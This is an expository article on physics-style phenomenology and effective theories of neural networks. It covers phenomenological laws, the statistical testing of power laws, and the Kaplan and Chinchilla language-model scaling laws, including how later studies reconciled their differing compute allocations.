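# Physics-style phenomenology and effective theories of neural networks

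## Studying neural networks as physicists study matter

Researchers in the physics-style programme study neural networks the way physicists study materials. A physicist studying a container of gas measures its pressure, volume and temperature rather than following each molecule. She finds a compact relation among these quantities, looks for a simplified theory that yields it, and checks that theory against new measurements. Researchers in this programme take the same steps with neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and machine translation.

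Two terms from physics recur in their work. A phenomenological law is a simple formula that relates measured quantities over a stated range without deriving the relation from underlying causes. Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, began as one. Boyle found it from measurements long before anyone could explain it by the motion of molecules. An effective theory is a simplified theory that includes only the quantities that matter at a chosen level of description, with stated limits on where it is valid.

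### Networks, training and loss

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. Without the non-linear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A layer's width, n, is its number of neurons, which is the length of the list it passes on. The network's depth, L, is its number of layers. The network's parameters are the weights and a few other adjustable numbers. Two neighbouring layers of width n have n² weights between them, so ten such connections at width 1,000 have ten million weights.

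The weights start at random values and training adjusts them. A loss function gives a number for the mismatch between the network's output and the desired one, and the average of that number over the training examples is the training loss. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

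$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla \text{loss}(w_t)$$

Here w is the set of all weights, t is the step number, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

A low training loss shows only that the network fits examples it has already seen. Users care about the test loss, which is the same average over examples held back from training. The two losses can differ, and why they are often close is a long-standing puzzle in the field. Deep networks commonly have far more parameters than training examples, enough to memorise every example. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo et al., 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which standard image classifiers learned completely random labels without error. Existing mathematical guarantees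 on test error are uninformative for networks this flexible, yet the same networks do well on unseen examples when they train on the true labels.

Language models learn from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the model to answer questions or follow instructions. Compute is the total arithmetic a training run uses.

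### Power laws on logarithmic axes

Many of the regularities that researchers have found in these quantities are power laws. If a network has N parameters and its test loss follows a power law, then

$$\text{loss} = a\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad \log(\text{loss}) = \log a - \alpha \log N$$

for some constants a and α. On ordinary axes this is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, it is a straight line, and the exponent is its slope (here −α, although writers usually quote α without the minus sign). A scaling law is a power law of this kind between a network's test loss and its number of parameters, its amount of training data or its compute.

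The exponent α strongly affects how many more parameters a network needs to lower its loss. Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters when α = 0.5, but 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many when α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only about a fifth. The line is also easy to extend to networks nobody has trained yet, which makes extrapolation tempting.

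### Tycho, Kepler and Newton

People in the field explain their position with a story from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent decades in the late sixteenth century recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler worked from those records and found compact laws, including a power law in which the time a planet takes to circle the Sun grows as the 3/2 power of the size of its orbit. Saturn's orbit is about 9.5 times as large as Earth's, and its year is a little over 29 Earth years, which is about 9.5 to the power 3/2. Kepler had no correct explanation for this law. Isaac Newton derived it from gravity, and his theory also covered moons and comets and explained that Kepler's law is only approximate because the planets have mass and pull on the Sun and on each other.

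Ziming Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, places the study of AI near the beginning of this sequence. He writes that it "largely remains at the Tycho stage" and that even the observations are primitive, because most people track a handful of performance scores. He considers talk of a Newtonian mechanics of AI premature.

In Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* (2026), Alexander Atanasov, a doctoral student in theoretical physics at Harvard University, says that Newton's route to gravity began with scaling laws relating the planets' periods to their distances. The article, which reports a study by Atanasov, Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan, says deep learning may still be in a similar Keplerian phase, with several empirical laws but no equivalent of the theory of gravity to explain them.

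The two placements are closer than they look. Atanasov has in mind the scaling laws, the nearest thing the field has to Kepler's laws. Liu counts them too, but he is struck by how short the list is, with only scaling laws and a few effects that appear during training. Both think the field still lacks its Newton. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful and see pieces of a theory, which they want to call "learning mechanics", already in place. But they also concede that no framework can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws across realistic settings. Matthieu Wyart of Johns Hopkins University makes the same admission about modern language models in the abstract of a September 2026 talk, published in the Simons Foundation's programme for its *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*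 meeting. He also announces a first theory for the case in which data is the limiting resource.

### Why networks suit the approach, and what makes them hard

Someone who studies a neural network can record every weight, intermediate value, gradient and loss at every training step, whereas Brahe could record only what he could see. The experimenter also knows the exact rule that updates the weights, having written it. Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning differs in this respect from other complex systems, whose equations of motion scientists usually have to infer from observations. Experiments are easy to repeat, at least at small scale. A researcher can train the same network again and change only the learning rate, a kind of control astronomers never had over planets. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, calls the physics of AI technically a simpler game than physics. He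 notes that physicists do not know whether the smallest particles they have found are the smallest that exist, whereas a network's smallest parts are neurons and weights and the largest thing is the network itself.

Knowing the parts of a neural network has not been enough to explain its behaviour. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. A modern system has hundreds of billions of parameters, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, and the whole process shifts with settings such as the learning rate. Liu expects that small-scale mechanisms can always explain large-scale behaviour in principle, but he admits that he has "no clue" yet how to find explanations that are simple and useful.

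The other great difficulty is the data. Physicists know the laws that gas molecules obey, but nobody has an equation that generates photographs or English prose. In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, Lenka Zdeborová (2020) argues that a theory cannot leave out the data, because the structure of the data, the architecture of the network and the training algorithm depend on each other. Engineers choose architectures that can represent the structure in the data in a form the algorithm can find. Computer scientists have also proved that training even very simple networks is computationally prohibitive on the worst possible data. Since training works in practice, something about real data must make it easy. Theorists therefore either assume a simple random form for the data and hope the choice matters little, or build artificial data whose rules they control.

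Scale is also a practical obstacle. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, so much of the evidence comes from small ones and may not carry over. Liu says an effect seen in a small model could grow, fade or turn into something else as models get larger. He bets on growth and transformation, and says that if every effect faded, he would side with the people who think only scale matters. This remains a bet until someone checks each effect at several model sizes.

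### Physicists in machine learning since 1982

The approach is older than deep learning. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield, in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of simple, equivalent units that stores patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a part of it. He presented memory as a collective property of many units, as magnetism is of many atoms, and argued that it depends only weakly on the details of the model. A signal-to-noise argument gave the network's capacity, which *Neural networks* (2023), a review of this tradition, puts at about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out the capacity with the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact in a disordered way. Elizabeth Gardner then asked how many patterns a network could store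 with the best possible weights. She computed the volume of the set of weights that store a given number of patterns. This volume shrinks as the number of patterns rises and reaches zero at a critical load.

Physicists extended Gardner's method to learning from examples and found that a network's performance on unseen data can jump from poor to good once it has trained on enough examples, much as a material changes phase. This work had peaked by the early 1990s. According to Carleo and colleagues, it had little influence on the people who built or analysed learning machines, who wanted guarantees that hold for any data. Zdeborová acknowledges that the early calculations covered only networks of at most two layers and data without structure, and did not solve the training process itself.

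Physicists returned to neural networks in large numbers in the second half of the 2010s, after deep networks had begun to win competitions. By 2019 the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara was running a programme on deep learning, and the main machine-learning conferences held workshops on physics. Some physicists studied scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma, both physicists at Johns Hopkins, co-wrote *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which proposes a theory of why the test loss of deep networks follows power laws. In 2024 Hopfield and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) credits Hopfield with a network that settles into stored patterns as its energy falls, and Hinton with the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics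 to learn the characteristic features of a set of examples. The prize honoured the use of physics to build learning machines, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that physics can explain the machines in use today.

Institutions now exist for that second task. The United States has an Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, whose listed research includes a solvable model of scaling laws by Maloney, Roberts and Sully. In 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy for mathematics and basic science, launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation under Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. Its 17 members include Zdeborová, Pehlevan and Wyart. The foundation's collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for four years.

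### Liu's case for plain observation

Liu thinks the field goes wrong in what it counts as a result. In a December 2025 essay that also sets out a method, he argues that AI journals and conferences accept two sorts of paper: those that improve performance, which don't need phenomenology, and those that tell a compelling story. A story is compelling if the phenomenon appears in many settings, which takes a lot of resources to demonstrate, or if it is surprising, which nobody can plan. Observations that meet neither condition go unpublished. Liu says he has discarded many of his own and spends an inordinate amount of time packaging the rest.

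Liu proposes a looser standard. A report of a phenomenon need not be immediately useful or form a complete story, and it may use any analytical tool that describes or predicts well. In exchange, he asks for controlled experiments on a toy model, a system simplified on purpose so that it can be solved or explored completely. Ideally, the model is small enough that a reader can reproduce the result in a single notebook on an ordinary processor. The experimenter should then describe it with as many different measurements as possible. Liu complains that researchers usually drop a toy model as soon as it has produced the effect they wanted, and he would rather they kept playing with it until they understood it from every side. He imagines one person publishing an observation, a second connecting it with another, a third unifying the two, a fourth adding theory, and a fifth turning the result into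 a better algorithm.

Requiring a phenomenon to appear in many settings makes more work for authors, but it also filters out patterns specific to one small model. Liu's version leaves that filtering to later researchers, so it works only if someone follows up.

### Empirics first and first principles first

Liu's essay describes one of two routes to a theory. The empirical route starts from measurements of trained networks, looks for a regularity, and only then seeks an explanation. The scaling laws came about this way. The first-principles route starts from the architecture, data, loss and training rule, and derives what must follow. Strictly, a first-principles theory has no fitted constants. Simon and colleagues call the first-principles route "bottom-up" and the empirical route "top-down", but other writers reverse the labels, so it is safer to avoid them.

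The deep linear network, one of the solvable cases that Simon and colleagues describe, is a good example of derivation. It has no non-linear function in any layer, so its output is the input multiplied by a chain of weight matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training is still non-linear because the weights multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, for suitable starting weights and simple random inputs, the equations of training separate into independent parts that can be solved exactly. The network learns the components of its task one after another, strongest first. Ordinary non-linear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, though this is an observation rather than a theorem.

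A derivation can be correct but describe a network that nobody would train. For example, theories that treat a network as linear in its parameters give exact predictions, but Simon and colleagues note that they leave out how hidden layers adapt to the data and so often overstate how many examples a real network needs. A regularity measured in real networks avoids this problem, but it may hold only over the range someone measured, or look simple only because of the choice of axes.

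## When a fitted curve counts as a law

For any set of measurements, it is possible to find a formula that fits. A polynomial with ten adjustable constants can pass exactly through ten points, but the fit gives no information about an eleventh. Scientists who call a formula a phenomenological law also expect it to hold, with the same constants, throughout its stated range, including at values nobody has measured, though they leave open why it holds.

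### How much a law explains

Nancy Cartwright's *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) is the best-known defence of phenomenological laws. She contrasts them with theoretical laws, which account for regularities among observable things using unobservable ones. She argues that theoretical laws explain a great deal but, taken literally, are false of almost every real situation. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, correctly describes how two bodies behave only if no electric or other force acts on them. In her view, phenomenological laws, with their corrections and limited range, do describe what happens.

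Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that a model can describe something accurately without explaining it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles gave the positions of the planets without explaining why they move, and a rooster's crowing predicts the sunrise without explaining it. Craver takes his criterion from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an explanation lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who knows why a relation holds also knows when it will break down. Craver illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to do it, apparently by following the rule "push from the end farther from the peanut". They kept following the rule after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and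 made it harmless.

A phenomenological law can nevertheless explain particular events. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) use the example of the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. If a girl heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps explain the pop because it gives the effect of temperature on volume. It does not explain why pV equals nRT, which requires an account of the molecules. They contrast this law with the regularity between falling barometers and storms. Smashing every barometer would not prevent a storm, because barometer readings and storms both depend on air pressure. So it matters whether the quantities in a law are causes or only symptoms. Scaling laws resemble the gas law because the loss changes when an engineer changes the number of parameters.

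Philosophers also disagree about how much of the mechanism an explanation must include. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Craver points out that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves denied that their equations explained the pulse. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* replies that they left out the molecular detail deliberately, and that the equations explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that even a false model can explain if it correctly captures how the outcome depends on the conditions. Her example is the Newtonian account of the tides, which relies on a gravitational force that general relativity does without. If Craver's critics are right, effective theories, which omit detail by design, can both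 predict and explain.

### Tests for a fitted formula

Whatever it explains, a formula should cover a wide range to count as a law, since a fit over a factor of two in x has had far less chance to fail than a fit over a factor of a million. It should also be accurate outside the fitted range, where nobody could have tuned the constants to match the data. *Physics of AI* (Liu, 2026) applies a looser version of this standard to its own predictions, counting them as successful when they are "broadly consistent" with new experiments, and sometimes when only the trend matches.

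A fitted formula's constants should stay the same when conditions change, or change according to a rule. The formula should do better than rivals with a similar number of adjustable constants. The strongest support comes when people can use a later theory to calculate the constants from separately measurable quantities, which gives the constants a meaning.

### Kepler, Balmer and the Titius–Bode rule

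Kepler's third law does well on all of these. He had six planets, whose distances from the Sun span a factor of about 25. Neptune, which astronomers found more than two centuries later, is 30.07 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The law gives it a year of 30.07 to the power 3/2, or 164.9 Earth years, and the observed value is about 164.8. The exponent also holds for the moons of Jupiter, although the constant in front differs. Callisto is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, and takes 9.43 times as long to go round, which is 4.46 to the power 3/2. Newton's theory accounts for the constant:

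$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{G(M+m)}\,a^3$$

Here T is the period, a the size of the orbit, G the gravitational constant, M the mass of the central body and m the mass of the orbiting body. The formula also gives the size of the error in Kepler's version, which uses the same constant for every planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its period is about 0.05 per cent shorter than it would be if Jupiter had no mass. Craver has this kind of knowledge in mind when he says that an explanation reveals where a relation fails.

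In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the four visible lines in the light of hydrogen. In ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) it is

$$\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

It gives 6562.1, 4860.8, 4340.0 and 4101.3, and the measurements he used agree to about one part in 40,000. Balmer had fitted one decimal constant and made a lucky choice of whole numbers. He then worked out the line for n = 7, at 3969.7 ångströms, and learned from a colleague that astronomers had already measured it, along with others further into the ultraviolet. Turning the formula upside down makes its structure clearer:

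$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2} - \frac{1}{n^2}\right), \qquad R = \frac{4}{3645.6}\ \text{per ångström}$$

Replacing the 2 with a 1 or a 3 gives two more families of lines, which Theodore Lyman and Friedrich Paschen found in the ultraviolet and the infrared in the following decades. In 1913 Niels Bohr calculated R from the charge and mass of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light. *Explaining models* (2004) treats Bohr's model of the atom as the first explanation of the hydrogen spectrum. Craver lists Balmer's formula among the models that predict but do not explain. The two judgements are compatible, because the formula was a good law for 28 years before anyone could explain it. Bohr's electrons moved in definite orbits, which later quantum mechanics abandoned, so his model is also a good candidate for one of Bokulich's explanatory fictions.

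The Titius–Bode rule shows that a formula can pass several of the tests and still be wrong. Johann Titius stated it in 1766, and Johann Bode popularized it a few years later. It gives a planet's distance from the Sun, in units of Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ, with m = 0 for Venus, 1 for Earth, 2 for Mars and so on.

| Body | Rule | Measured | Error | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% | before 1766 |
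| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% | before 1766 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | before 1766 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% | before 1766 |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | before 1766 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | +5% | before 1766 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% | 1846 |

Uranus and Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, both turned up close to where the rule placed them, so an astronomer in 1801 who cared only about predictions outside the fitted data had good reason to believe it. But the rule already had visible weaknesses. It used five choices to fit six planets: three constants, an exception for Mercury, which would otherwise be at 0.55, and an empty place between Mars and Jupiter. The prediction for Uranus was also less impressive than it looked, since doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.1, which is closer. And nobody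 has derived the 0.4, the 0.3 or the doubling from gravity. Kepler's law had none of these weaknesses, and it later worked for Neptune.

### Statistical warnings about power laws

Power laws need particular care because many datasets look roughly straight on logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) examines claims that quantities such as city populations follow a power-law distribution, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x to the power −α, usually only above some minimum value. A scaling law instead relates one measured quantity to another, but much of the paper's advice still applies.

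The traditional way to fit a power law is to plot a histogram of the data on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares. When Clauset and colleagues did this with 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, they got an exponent of 1.5. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49. But one can fit a power law to any data, so an accurate exponent does not show that the data follow one. Clauset and colleagues also drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), and all three samples looked roughly straight on the plot.

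An analyst can test a power-law fit in three steps. She first estimates the exponent and the minimum value above which the power law is supposed to hold. She then generates at least a thousand artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits a power law to each, and measures the distance between each data set and its own fit. If no more than a tenth of these distances exceed the distance between the real data and the fitted law, she rejects the power law. If the power law survives, she compares it with rival distributions by checking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

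They applied this test to 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws. It rejected seven, including earthquake intensities, wildfire sizes and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but nine of those were also plausible log-normals. They found only one case truly convincing, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. Some published exponents were also wrong. For a network of interacting yeast proteins, the published exponent was 2.44, and they obtained 3.1 with an uncertainty of 0.3.

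In a sceptical 2012 article in *Science*, Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter wrote that the data behind reported power laws are typically insufficient, and that knowledge of the mechanisms is almost always too limited for the finding to be useful. They also noted that adding up many heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are fairly common, generally produces a power-law tail, so a power law can appear without any interesting cause.

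*Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, disputed their claim that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical tests, and found "resounding support" for power laws in the same results. The claim was wrong, since most of the data sets passed the first test, but a log-normal would also pass that test, so the support for power laws is weak. Shalizi answered that in ten of twelve cases the power law holds only with an exponential cut-off, which makes the largest events much rarer. The blogger agreed that this reduced the worst-case fears.

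### Three curves that agree and then part

Clauset and colleagues add that two formulas can be indistinguishable over the measured range and still differ enormously beyond it. A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that the true relation is the power law y = x to the power −0.1, and that someone measures it between x = 1 and x = 100. The curve falls from 1 to 0.631. A straight line in log x through the same two endpoints is

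$$y = 1 - 0.1845\,\log_{10} x$$

The second curve stays within 2.7 per cent of the power law between the endpoints. A third curve, y = 0.3 + 0.7x^(−0.163), also passes through both endpoints and stays within 2 per cent of the power law between them, but it levels off towards 0.3 as x grows.

| x | Power law | Line in log x | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
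| 10 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.781 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.262 | 0.456 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | −0.107 | 0.374 |

If y cannot be negative, as with a language model's loss, the line in log x must fail before x = 263,000, where it reaches zero. An analyst can therefore discard it without another measurement. The curve with a floor gives no impossible values, so the analyst needs more data or a theory to determine whether a floor exists.

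By a common rule of thumb, a power law needs a straight line on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. In the example, x spans two orders of magnitude, but y changes by a factor of only 1.6. With an exponent of 0.1, y falls a hundredfold only when x grows by a factor of 10²⁰, so scaling laws with exponents this small cannot meet the rule in practice. A wider range of x still helps. At x = 10,000, the line in log x is a third below the power law and the curve with a floor is 15 per cent above it, so measurements accurate to a few per cent would tell the three apart.

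## Neural scaling laws: what was measured and how well the fits hold

Neural scaling laws have exponents about as small as the one in that example, and the competing formulas are just as hard to tell apart. Most of the debate is about three sets of measurements published between 2017 and 2022.

### The founding measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. For each of four tasks, they took a leading network of the time, shuffled its training data and took subsets, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the version of the network with the lowest error on held-out data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In every task, the lowest error followed a power law in the amount of data.

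| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Classifying images | Best guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Classifying images | Right label not among the five best guesses | 0.488 |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 and could not account for these values. Changing the network shifted the line but barely changed its slope. Two-layer and four-layer LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and a quite different recurrent network all gave nearly the same exponent for next-word prediction. Changing the error measure did change the slope, as the two rows for images show, so the exponent depends on both the task and the error measure.

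Hestness and colleagues described a learning curve with three parts. With very little data the network does no better than guessing, then its error falls as a power law, and finally the error levels off at a floor that more data cannot lower. They reached the floor only on toy problems. Their largest runs drifted above the power-law line, starting at 10 per cent of the text collection for word models and 2 per cent for character models. They interpreted the drift as a sign of poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. That diagnosis is reasonable, but giving extra tuning to the points that miss the line makes the fit look better than it would if all points were tuned equally.

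Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, in which the network's representation of each token draws on all the tokens before it. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource was in short supply, they found

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

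where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Against compute, with N and D chosen as well as possible, the exponent was 0.050. A single formula covers the case in which both N and D matter:

$$\text{loss} = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. In this formula, the loss falls to zero as N and D grow without limit, which is impossible for real text because nobody can predict it perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trends must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

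Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. Their group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which should equal the unpredictability of the text. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is a smoothed training loss, which is a fair stand-in for the test loss because the model reads each token only once, so every batch is new to it.

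### Dividing a compute budget

Engineers fit these formulas mainly to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. If C is fixed, a network with twice as many parameters can be trained on only half as many tokens.

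To find the best size, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$\text{loss}(N) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term falls as N grows and the third rises, so the loss has a minimum in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

$$\alpha A\,N^{-\alpha} = \beta B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

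and solving for N gives

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{C}{6N^{*}} \propto C^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The irreducible loss E drops out because it does not depend on N. With the unrounded fit values α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the best N grows as C to the power 0.46 and the best D as C to the power 0.54. If α and β were equal, both powers would be exactly one half, and the best use of four times the compute would be to double both the network and the text. Substituting the best N and D into the formula shows that the loss above E falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.155 here.

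Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split between parameters and data in two ways that do not need the formula. First, they traced the lowest loss that any of their runs reached at each level of compute, and found that the best N grows as compute to the power 0.50. Second, they trained networks of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the best size, which gave a power of 0.49. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. For a thousand times the compute, a power of 0.73 means 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the data, while a power of 0.5 means 32 times as much of each.

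GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion, had each trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

### Why the two allocations differed

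Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model, so when they took a result from partway through a run, the model had not yet trained at the low final rates. Two later investigations tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap.

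Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, in N because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table makes up most of a small model but a negligible fraction of a large one. Pearce and Song fitted its size as about 47,500 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. By that formula, a model with a million other parameters has 5.7 million in all, and one with a billion has 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase by Kaplan's count is then only a 182-fold increase in the whole model, so Kaplan's exponent is too large.

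They checked this in two ways. First, they generated artificial loss curves from the Chinchilla formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes. Fitting these curves with Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out the embedding, gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Second, they trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Changing the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49, but using a single untuned learning rate for all the models raised it to 0.58.

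Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the experiment at larger scale, with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They began with a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time. For two web-text datasets, the table gives the exponent for how the best N grows with compute, and R², the share of the variation that the fitted straight line explains.

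| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.998, 0.999 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.998, 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.994, 0.993 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.999, 0.998 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer, without lowering the rate | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.998, 0.997 |

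The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more tokens than would otherwise have been optimal to complete it. This inflated the optimal number of training tokens, D, at low compute budgets, and the optimal number of parameters, N, then grew faster as the budget increased. The batch size mattered because small models trained with half a million tokens per step took only a few hundred steps.

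Kaplan and colleagues noticed the batch problem and later corrected for it with a formula, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Pearce and Song explain the drop from 0.73 to 0.50, whereas Porian and colleagues start from the uncorrected 0.88. The two analyses therefore attribute different shares of the gap to each factor, though both put the counting first.

R² never falls below 0.99 in the table, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line both when the exponent was 0.86 and when it was 0.50. The confidence intervals on RefinedWeb were narrow, from 0.82 to 0.85 at the start and from 0.49 to 0.50 at the end, because such intervals cover the scatter of the points but not mistakes in the set-up. Kaplan and colleagues also derived an exponent of 0.71 from their formula for learning curves, close to the 0.73 they had measured, but both numbers came from the same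 kind of run and so had the same errors.

### What the floor does to an exponent

The two papers also disagreed about how quickly the loss itself falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 before their batch correction, against 0.155 or more for Hoffmann and colleagues. Most of this gap comes from the term E. If the reducible loss falls as C to the power −γ, then the slope of the total loss on a log-log plot is

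$$-\gamma \times \frac{\text{loss}-E}{\text{loss}}$$

A refit of the Chinchilla data gives an exponent γ = 0.178 and a loss floor E = 1.82. At a loss of 2.73, a third of the loss is reducible and the log-log slope is −0.059, which is nearly Kaplan's value. The formula reaches this loss at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues explored. At Chinchilla's budget the loss is 1.97, only 8 per cent of it is reducible, and the slope is −0.014. A power law fitted without a floor will therefore have a smaller exponent when the data come from larger compute budgets.

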